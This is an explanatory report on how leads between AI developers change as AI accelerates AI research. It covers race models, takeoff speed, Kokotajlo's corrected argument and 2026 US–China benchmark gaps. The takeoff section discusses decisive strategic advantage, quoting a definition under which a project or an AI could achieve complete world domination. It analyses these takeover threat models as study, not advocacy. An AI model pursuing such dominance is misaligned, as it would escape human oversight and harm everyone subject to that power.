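# How a lead between AI developers grows or shrinks as AI progress accelerates

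## What a lead between AI developers is

A lead between AI developers is how far one company or country is ahead of another in developing capable artificial intelligence. It is usually measured in months. If the follower's best system today equals the one the leader had six months ago, the leader has a time lead of six months. Such leads have become a subject of study because AI can now do part of AI research, so better AI may speed up the development of the next AI. If progress became ten times faster, a developer six months behind would trail by as much capability as one five years behind does now. The time lead could also change, because the follower may speed up as well, copy the leader, steal from it or run short of chips.

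### Frontier developers, compute and algorithms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It collects a very large body of text and other data, trains a neural network on it using thousands of chips for weeks or months, and then trains the network further to answer questions, write code and use software tools. Between these large training runs, researchers test changes on smaller models and include the changes that work in the next large run.

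Better models come mostly from more compute and better algorithms. Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres, power) that a developer uses to train, run and experiment on models. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that produce a better model with the same compute, or an equally good model with less. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, the compute used in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year. Together these raise "effective" training compute, the amount that would be needed to match a run using older algorithms, more than tenfold a year. Improvements after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, add perhaps another threefold, though that figure is an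 informal estimate by Anthropic. These rates date from March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant very little, and GPT-4 could answer hard questions about law and science.

A lead that rests on algorithms is easier to lose than one that rests on chips. A rival can learn an algorithm by reading a published paper, hiring away an engineer or working out the method from the product, but it cannot copy a data centre.

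### When AI does the research

A research project at a frontier developer consists of proposing a change, writing the code, starting the experiment, watching for faults, reading the results and deciding what to try next. AI systems can take over some of these jobs before others, and more of them as the systems improve. The resulting loop, in which better AI speeds up development of the next AI, is called research feedback.

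The strength of the loop depends on how much of the work the AI does. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group notes on the fourth chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), gives an example. Suppose Google makes it 10 per cent faster to find things with its search engine. Google's own staff use the engine for perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours, so the improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times faster. This feedback loop is too weak to notice. If Google's products also drove its employees to work, organised their thoughts and so on, a 10 per cent gain in all of them would make the staff close to 10 per cent more productive. Bostrom used the word "crossover" for the point past which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

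*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how fast research effort would grow near that point. The compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each year models of a given ability needed about a tenth as much compute to run, so the number of AI workers of that ability could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If human and AI effort each count as 1 on the day they are equal, a year later humans contribute 1.04 and AI systems 25, so the total has grown from 2 to about 26. This assumes that the trends hold until that day. It also measures only effort, which leads to progress only if the necessary experiments can be run, and those take compute and time.

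### Race models

A race model is a simplified description of such a contest with four parts: the actors, a rule for how each progresses, a prize, and a rule for who gets it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest. The actors are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

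Now suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth less than *s* − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore won't try to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to the limit of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's project has a 30 per cent chance of success and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the chance of success to 60 per cent.

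In this model, the leader can take safety precautions only up to the size of its lead without losing first place. Knowing the size of the lead can make disaster more likely, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut back on safety. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a one-half chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and a two-thirds chance when every team knows everyone's.

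The model doesn't include time. Each team gets its capability once and Δ never changes, so the model can show how a leader would use its lead but not whether the lead would last. To show that, the law of progress has to specify how fast each developer moves at each moment, given its own level, its compute and what it can learn from the other. The rule for the prize may also need to change, because coming first by a day might win nothing.

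### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which research feedback takes AI from automating AI engineering to far surpassing human experts, but definitions vary. Bostrom measured takeoff from a machine with human-level general intelligence to superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's). He called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A takeoff that lasts a few years can therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, so people who argue about "slow takeoff" sometimes mean different things by the term.

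Decisive strategic advantage is also Bostrom's term. It means a superiority in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable" a project or an AI "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. A power may have such an advantage and choose not to use it. In Bostrom's example, the United States had one in nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War, but the moral, economic, political and human costs of a war of conquest were too high. One participant in the reading group's next session, Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), disputed the example, arguing that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing most of its manufacturing to the German invasion and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

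### The dispute over fast and gradual takeoff

Researchers were debating the value of a short lead before Bostrom's book. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated at length whether a single AI project could improve itself fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) worried that invention could become so fast that a rival only a few months behind would be many technological generations behind, which might let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power. They did not expect AI weapons as such to upset the balance between great powers, since a state slightly behind can still deter with older weapons. Bostrom's book proposed that a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). He expected effort to climb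 once AI reached human level, at first because money and attention would flow in and later because the AI would do the work itself, and he expected the difficulty to hold steady or fall. Under those conditions the first project could finish its takeoff before the second had properly begun one. Bostrom thought that a few months' sole possession of superintelligence might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that the leading project might get one even if the takeoff were not fast.

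Grace laid out the argument for a fast or moderate takeoff in ten steps and did not think it held. The step she found most controversial was the claim that high effort before crossover either produces explosive growth on its own or means that crossover is near. Christiano objected more generally, in a 2018 essay, that a worse version of a machine is easier to build and so comes earlier, and that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. By the time anyone could build a system able to dominate everybody, he argued, many others would already have slightly weaker systems. He acknowledged nuclear weapons as one big exception. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased the gradual picture as resembling the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing together, trading and stealing technology, and forming coalitions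 against whoever is in front. He then argued against this picture, but later decided that his argument contained a big mistake. Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that almost having a technology often brings almost none of its effects, since chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have not built spaceships.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a 2014 comment on Grace's post, he also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. So the disagreement is mainly about the law of progress and how much the world will have changed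 before the last stretch. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded that slow takeoffs are likely to keep the balance of power closer to the existing one and leave more time for safety work. Sotala doubted that takeoff speed determines whether a lead becomes decisive, because a modest edge in one critical ability, such as biological warfare, might be enough if attack is easier than defence.

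### Who needs an estimate

Governments need a definition of a lead because they are choosing policies whose value is measured in months. Export controls on AI chips, for example, sacrifice some trade and goodwill to delay a rival. This looks like a good bargain if research feedback turns a small delay into a large gap in capability, and a poor one if the rival can catch up by copying. People who favour racing tend to assume the delay will become a large gap. *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, opens with the claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written more mildly of "robust military superiority", a phrase quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*.

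A government that pauses its own developers also has to know how long the followers would need to catch up. An agreement to pause together is no easier to judge. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, which makes cheating hard to detect, and that a state that cheated successfully might become strong enough to ignore any sanctions. Judging such an agreement therefore also means estimating how long a cheat would need to build a lead that large.

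A developer that is six months ahead can spend some of that time testing a model before training the next one, or working out why the model misbehaves, and still come first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the amount of time available for this is fixed. In a takeoff, it may change from month to month, and how far a month's delay sets the developer back would change with it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the last hundred years of history run ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People do not think any faster, so they would have to rely on what they had worked out beforehand, which is a reason to do the calculations early.

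Most steps in analyzing a lead depend on the results of earlier ones, so their order matters. An analyst first chooses a definite unit for the lead, since a lead in months can hold steady while the gap in capability grows, and then measures the current lead. The next steps are to choose a growth law for AI that does AI research and identify the inputs, above all compute, that limit how far a leader can pull away. The analyst then accounts for the ways followers can catch up, through copying, theft of models and methods, or the discovery of a new method that erases the lead. The estimate also includes what the leader may do to slow rivals down or take scarce resources first. After these steps, the analyst can set a threshold for a decisive lead, consider what happens to the lead if the leader slows or stops, and calculate the results.

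## How to state a lead: in months, in capability and in time to catch up

"Six months behind" can describe either a time lead or a catch-up time, and the same lead can also be stated as a capability gap, such as points on a test. Let *A*(*t*) be the leader's capability in month *t* and *B*(*t*) the follower's. The time lead is how many months ago the leader was at the follower's present level, which is the *L* for which *A*(*t* − *L*) = *B*(*t*). The capability gap is the difference between the two on one date, *A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*), or their ratio, *A*(*t*)/*B*(*t*). The catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving today, which is the *T* for which *B*(*t* + *T*) = *A*(*t*).

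An analyst can measure a lead in months by finding the date when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best and counting the months since then. Measuring a lead in capability requires only current test scores. Time to catch up is always a forecast, because it depends on how fast the follower will improve.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes the three measures in a model of two countries. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to reach a leader that halted, because most of its progress comes from copying and less remains to copy as it gets close. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much compute as the leader and did no copying would need only 4.4 months, because compute has grown since the leader covered the same ground. The six and twelve months come from a scenario by the AI Futures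 Project, a forecasting group, so they are not measurements. In this model, a government that plans a pause around a "six-month lead" might have a year before the follower catches up, or a little over four months.

Leads are sometimes stated in compute, as when Anthropic describes the democracies as having a substantial compute lead over China. A compute ratio helps to predict a lead, but it is not one of the three measures. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project credits the United States with five times China's compute and still expects China to be only three to six months behind. Both can be true because each country divides its chips among many companies, and a frontier model depends on the compute in one project. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tracks the gap in score between the top model and the models ranked 10th, 20th and 50th, but turning such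 a gap into months also requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

### A follower on the same path

If the follower reaches every level of capability exactly *L* months after the leader did, so that *B*(*t*) = *A*(*t* − *L*), then the time lead is *L* on every date. This is because the leader was at the follower's present level at *t* − *L* and, as long as capability keeps rising, on no other date. The result holds for any shape of the leader's path, including a straight line, an exponential or something much steeper.

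If the follower is *L* months behind, its capability *B*(*t*) equals the leader's earlier capability, *A*(*t* − *L*). If the leader stops at time *t* and the follower keeps to its path, the follower catches up in *L* months, since *B*(*t* + *L*) = *A*(*t*). The catch-up time therefore equals the lead in months, and only the capability gap depends on how capability grows over time. Measured as a difference, the gap is *A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* − *L*), which is the progress the leader made in its last *L* months. If progress speeds up, the leader makes more progress in *L* months, so the gap widens.

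A follower will repeat the leader's path if each developer's speed depends only on its own capability, and in the same way for both. In symbols, d*A*/d*t* = *g*(*A*) for the leader and d*B*/d*t* = *g*(*B*) for the follower. The follower then takes as long as the leader did to get from any level to the next, so if it reached one level six months late, it reaches them all six months late.

The condition also requires the follower's other inputs to trail by the same interval. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that copies nothing stays exactly six months behind if it has half the leader's compute, which is what the leader had when it was at the follower's level. The follower gains on the leader if it has more compute than that and falls further behind if it has less. Copying also breaks the condition, because what a follower can copy depends on the leader's current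 level.

### Three growth laws with a six-month lead

The first case is linear growth. Capability is a test score that rises by 2 points a month, and the leader starts at 100. A follower six months behind is at 88 and will stay 12 points behind as long as both scores keep rising at that rate. The ratio of the leader's score to the follower's falls from 1.14 to 1.09 over two years.

If capability grows exponentially and doubles every four months, a constant six-month lead equals one and a half doublings, so the leader's capability stays at 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the follower's. The difference between them grows at the same rate as their capabilities. If the follower starts at 1 and the leader at 2.8, a year later both have doubled three times, to 8 and 22.6, and the difference has gone from 1.8 to 14.6.

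In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the level already reached. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. If that date is month 24, the leader's capability in month *t* is *C*/(24 − *t*), where *C* is a constant, and its first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6 and the next 3. The follower, six months behind, is at *C*/(30 − *t*), so the leader is (30 − *t*)/(24 − *t*) times as capable.

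| Growth law | What the row gives | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 points a month | Difference in points | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Exponential, doubling in 4 months | Leader ÷ follower | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Hyperbolic, diverging at month 24 | Leader ÷ follower | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 |
| All three | Time lead in months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the hyperbolic row, the lead in time is unchanged after 23 months, but the leader's capability has grown from 1.25 times the follower's to seven times. Both descriptions fit the same facts. When the leader's curve diverges, the follower has only reached the level the leader passed in month 18.

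No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last months of the hyperbolic case are an idealisation. Research feedback may not follow such a curve even for a while. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to get than recent models based on economics suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without having such an asymptote. On a path without one, a six-month lead would still give a rising ratio between leader and follower, but the ratio would stay finite at every date.

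Whether a gap is widening can also depend on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes linear, and a constant ratio of 2.8 becomes a constant difference of one and a half doublings. The same lead therefore grows on a chart of raw capability but stays constant on a logarithmic one. The time lead is six months on both charts, because it depends only on when the leader passed the follower's current level. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how much those six months are worth.

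In Gan's model, for example, capability runs from 0, for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months and covers the second half of that range in about the last three months. A follower repeating that path six months late would be 0.06 behind when the leader is at 0 and 0.71 behind when the leader reaches 1. The capability gap would have grown twelvefold while the time lead stayed at six months. The scenario assumes the 18 months, and a different capability index would give a different multiple.

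One way to avoid choosing an index is to express the lead as years of progress at today's pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the chance that AI improving AI software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and the chance that it would compress more than ten at about 20 per cent. If three years of progress took place in one year, a six-month lead would equal, on average over that year, a year and a half of progress at today's pace. If ten years of progress took place, it would equal five years.

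### A speed-up that reaches everyone

So far each developer has sped up when its own capability rose, so the follower has sped up later than the leader. But some causes of faster progress, such as published ideas or cheaper chips, reach every developer at the same time. Suppose the leader is 6 units of capability ahead, and both developers go from 1 unit a month to 10 units a month on the same date. The leader stays 6 units ahead, but the follower can now cover 6 units in 0.6 months, or about 18 days, so its catch-up time drops at once from 6 months to 0.6. The time lead takes 18 days to fall to 0.6 months, because until then the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at the old speed.

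Suppose instead that each developer gets the tenfold speed-up only when it reaches a certain capability, because its own AI can't do the research until then. The leader advances 10 units a month for six months before the follower speeds up. The gap grows from 6 units to 60, but the time lead is still six months. To predict what happens to a lead, an analyst therefore has to know both how much AI will speed up research and whether the speed-up comes on a certain date or when each developer reaches a certain capability.

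Most real cases mix the two, and the law can be extended to cover them by making each developer's speed *c*(*t*) × *g*(its own capability), where *c* is a multiplier that everyone shares on a given date and *g* is the effect of the developer's own AI on its research. If we count time in research-months, so that a calendar month in which *c* is 10 counts as ten, *c* drops out. Both developers then follow the same law, and the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed number of research-months. The lead in calendar months is that number divided by *c*, or by the average of *c* over the period if it is changing. The shared multiplier determines the length of the lead in calendar months, and the developers' own feedback determines how large a capability gap it produces. The lead in calendar months can therefore shrink while the gap in capability grows.

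Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so the pace of research doubles every year. If a follower six months behind matched the leader's compute from then on, the time lead would shrink to 2.7 months after one year and 1.3 months after two. This would happen even without copying, because the follower would do each piece of research with more compute than the leader had when it did the same work.

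Sharing can also close the capability gap. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes research feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much an improvement adds to the productivity of further research with how much harder the next improvement has become. Above 1, improvements build on each other. As a made-up example, suppose each of two developers has a reproduction number of 0.6 on its own and gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. An improvement that both have then has a combined number of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it grows, while an advantage that only one has has a number of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it fades. The field accelerates even though neither developer could do so alone. The advantage fades this fast only because transfer is strong. If each had 0.9 on its own and gained 0.2 from the other,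 the combined number would still be 1.1, but an advantage would fade much more slowly, at 0.7.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

An argument about whether a gradual takeoff could leave one project dominant confused these cases, and the confusion went unnoticed for some time. Daniel Kokotajlo granted in 2019 that the future might resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He estimated that a 30-year lead would have been enough for world domination in the industrial era, and concluded that 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a takeoff. Leads of that length are common among technology companies. It remained to be shown that a project could keep such a lead.

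In a toy model, a project can extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which some people had argued was necessary. Each project chooses whether to publish each of its innovations or keep it private. A project can use its own private innovations and all the public ones. The project with the largest private hoard therefore has access to the most innovations, even if the others together produce far more. It innovates slightly faster than the second project, so its hoard pulls further ahead. If a project's rate of innovation rises with the number of innovations it can use, the gap grows faster still.

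In his hypothetical example, the leading companies stop publishing and the front-runner is a year ahead. Leaks and spying cut the lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that he equates six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. Ten to a hundred times six months is actually 5 to 50 years, so the lead in his example could fall on either side of his 30-year mark.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a more serious fault in his own argument, which he described in Kokotajlo (2021), *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to be the same number of years ahead. Readers had criticized the step about keeping the lead, but as far as he could tell, none had noticed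 this error.

The review gives a simpler version of the model, in which each project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it has access to. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, each one's stock of ideas grows exponentially, and those behind follow the leader's path after a delay. The leader's advantage in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compared a leader and a follower to identical cars accelerating up the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them increases, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top.

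He then assumed that the leading project discovers 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and that the other 90 per cent are public. This is like a strong wind that blows equally on both cars and supplies 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration. The lead grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in clock time.

Suppose there are 900 public ideas, and the leader has hoarded 100 more and the follower 10, which puts the leader 90 ideas ahead. Each year brings 90 new public ideas, the leader adds 10 of its own, and the follower, with slightly fewer ideas to work from, adds about 9. At 99 ideas a year, the follower would need eleven months to reach the leader's present total. If all these rates rise tenfold, the follower gets 990 ideas a year and needs 33 days. The leader's advantage grows by about 9 ideas in the first year at the faster rates, but it would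 have to grow by about 810 for the leader to be eleven months ahead again. Kokotajlo said that holding a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

His "clock time" is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present total, so it is strictly a catch-up time. In the two-car case, this equals the time lead because the follower takes the leader's path after a delay. When a speed-up reaches everyone, the catch-up time falls first and the time lead falls later.

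Kokotajlo still thought that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. If the first claim is right, the correction can be illustrated with a project that is three years ahead but needs a thirty-year lead. A tenfold speed-up cuts the required lead to three years. If the speed-up comes from the project's own AI, and the follower has to wait for its own, the project's lead is still three years and is now enough. If the speed-up reaches everyone, the project's lead shrinks to 0.3 years, which is still a tenth of what it needs.

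One reader of the review thought the flaw changed only the timing and that the essay's main claim still held. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still produce a dominant project, but said his argument for it now pointed nearly the opposite way, because the more widely progress is spread, the stronger the automatic force against a long lead. Another reader asked whether dominance would depend on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky" for tying dominance to clock time and then letting the necessary time shrink. He thought a better model might tie dominance directly to ideas, and that a good test would be historical data on whether the necessary lead had fallen as fast as the output of ideas rose. If dominance depends on the lead in ideas, a tenfold speed-up shared by both projects leaves the leader's advantage unchanged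 at 90 ideas.

How much of the 2019 argument still holds depends mostly on how much of the leader's progress comes from research done by others. Kokotajlo's figure of 90 per cent was an illustration. He also considered a takeoff lasting several years in which one corporation starts out doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research, and thought this would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

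## How large the leads are now

In mid-2026, the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind the best American ones on the broadest public index of AI capability, and the top two American developers were level with each other. The Chinese lag is about six weeks on another index. The two indexes differ mostly because they use different tests, and partly because they use different rules for matching one model with another.

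### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Finding out when a leader passed a certain level requires a scale that covers models released years apart. No single test covers that range, because a test hard enough to measure today's models would have been too hard for every model of 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from developers and test makers. By June 2026 the index covered 168 models.

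Epoch uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different exams. Each model has an unknown capability *C*, and each test has an unknown difficulty *D* and slope *a*. The model's expected score on the test is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch picks the values that best fit all the observed scores together, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

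Anthropic has adopted the same method. On its version of the scale, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty just under 130. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the fitted numbers predict a score slightly below 50 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, which actually scored 50.4. The method works even when a model hasn't taken every test, and nobody has to choose the weights by hand. But it gives each model a single number, so a developer that is ahead in coding and behind in mathematics comes out somewhere in the middle.

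### The United States and China

Between 2023 and December 2025, the best Chinese models lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

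Epoch's comparison stops there, but its rule can also be applied to the scores it has published since. On 16 June 2026 the best Chinese score was 153.2, for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The best American score first exceeded that by more than a point on 11 December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro, so China was 6.1 months behind. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. From the first test results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, which falls between the scores of two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier.

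On those numbers, the lag was 7.1 months the day before Kimi K3 came out and 4.4 months the day after. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops. It is lowest right after a release, so an average over a year is safer to quote than the latest reading.

The catch-up time is longer than the time lead of about five months. Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, with an estimated score of 161. Extending the trend of Chinese models, scaling01 expects one to reach that score in March 2027, nearly eight months after Kimi K3, with a 90 per cent range from late December to mid-June.

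### Companies, and open against closed models

GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models have led since then, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, even one well within the margin of error, so real leads lasted somewhat longer.

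The same matching rule gives each developer's lag behind the frontier, regardless of which developer held the frontier. These are the lags on 16 June 2026, calculated from Epoch's scores.

| Developer and model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 3.4 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 154.6 | 4.3 |
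| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6.1 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 6.1 |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 6.9 |

Google and Meta were closer to the leading Chinese developers than to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a claim that the United States is six months ahead describes only the lead held by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while the leading American models are closed. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points, from January 2026. That is slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

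The four-month estimate may be too low. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Applying the rule from the US–China comparison to Epoch's June scores puts the open-weight Kimi K2.6 five months behind at release. The four-month estimate is probably lower because it used a more generous matching rule or an earlier set of scores.

### Why 39 points can be seven months

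The 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index reports a much smaller gap, stating that the difference in performance between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The evidence is the leaderboard of LM Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent (1,503 to 1,464), according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026).

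The percentage gap is meaningless because Arena scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, and only the difference between two ratings matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any model's chance of beating another. On the usual Elo formula, a model with a 39-point lead wins 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) of the votes, or about 56 per cent. A model with a 300-point lead wins 85 per cent.

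A 56 per cent win rate is a small edge, but it can correspond to a lead of several months. If the top rating rises by 20 points a month, the leader was at the follower's level two months ago, and if it rises by 5 points a month, nearly eight months ago. In the same month as the Stanford figure, the best Chinese score on the ECI was 148.4, for Kimi K2.5. The American frontier had passed that level with GPT-5 in August 2025, which made the lag about seven months. Arena voters also ask many questions that both models answer well, and those questions don't reveal a stronger model's advantage.

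The best closed model's lead over the best open one on Arena grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in the 2026 report, while the gap between the two countries narrowed.

### Do developers that are behind improve faster?

Shrinking gaps on a leaderboard suggest that trailing developers improve more than leaders. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, a study from November 2026, tests this with Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. It covers eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and 12 developers that had each replaced their top model at least four times, for a total of 106 replacements. For each replacement, the study compares how far the old model trailed the best rival in a category with how much the new model improved there. Each extra 10 points of deficit was associated with about 4.8 points of extra improvement.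 The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and the extra improvement per 10 points of deficit was larger in 2026 (8.5 points) than in 2025 (4.6 points).

Suppose a developer is usually 30 points behind in mathematics but is 40 behind before its next release. The regression predicts that about half of the extra 10 points will disappear. It does not predict whether the usual 30-point deficit will shrink, because the equation has a separate baseline for every developer in every category, and that baseline includes any permanent deficit. A developer could therefore fit the equation perfectly and still stay 30 points behind forever.

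The researchers checked whether chance errors in the ratings explained part of the slope. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its deficit looks larger, and so does the next model's improvement. They split 116,257 Arena votes at random into two halves, rated the models separately on each, and found that chance alone produced a slope of about 0.10, far too small to explain 0.48. But the check covers only errors in the ratings. A developer that releases a model that really is weak in mathematics, and then an ordinary one, also produces a positive slope without learning anything from its rivals.

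Copying is the explanation that matters most for a forecast, but the data don't support it. When the researchers separated the deficit into the developer's own score and the rival's, a stronger rival did not predict a better next model (the coefficient was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12). A developer's own low score did predict large gains. Copying could still be happening, since a rival's rating is a poor measure of how much of its method has leaked.

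The study also found that the leader's rating margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent between July 2024 and September 2026, and its margin over the 50th by 66 per cent. The lower-ranked models may still be as many months behind as before, because the same time lead produces half the margin when the top rating rises half as fast.

### How the measurement goes wrong

Outsiders date a model by its release, but its developer may have had it much longer. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Such delays distort estimates of the lead only if they differ between the two sides. If the leader waits seven months and the follower three,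 the true lead is four months longer than the release dates imply. scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in American companies adds about a month to the present gap.

When the leader holds back a model because it is so capable, the time lead calculated from public release dates is still right, since an earlier model had already passed the follower's present level. But the capability gap and the catch-up time are larger than outsiders can see. In July 2026 scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 looked close only because Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet released their next models. Both companies began releasing those models in early September, which raised the highest public capability level but did not change the date on which the leaders had passed Kimi K3's level.

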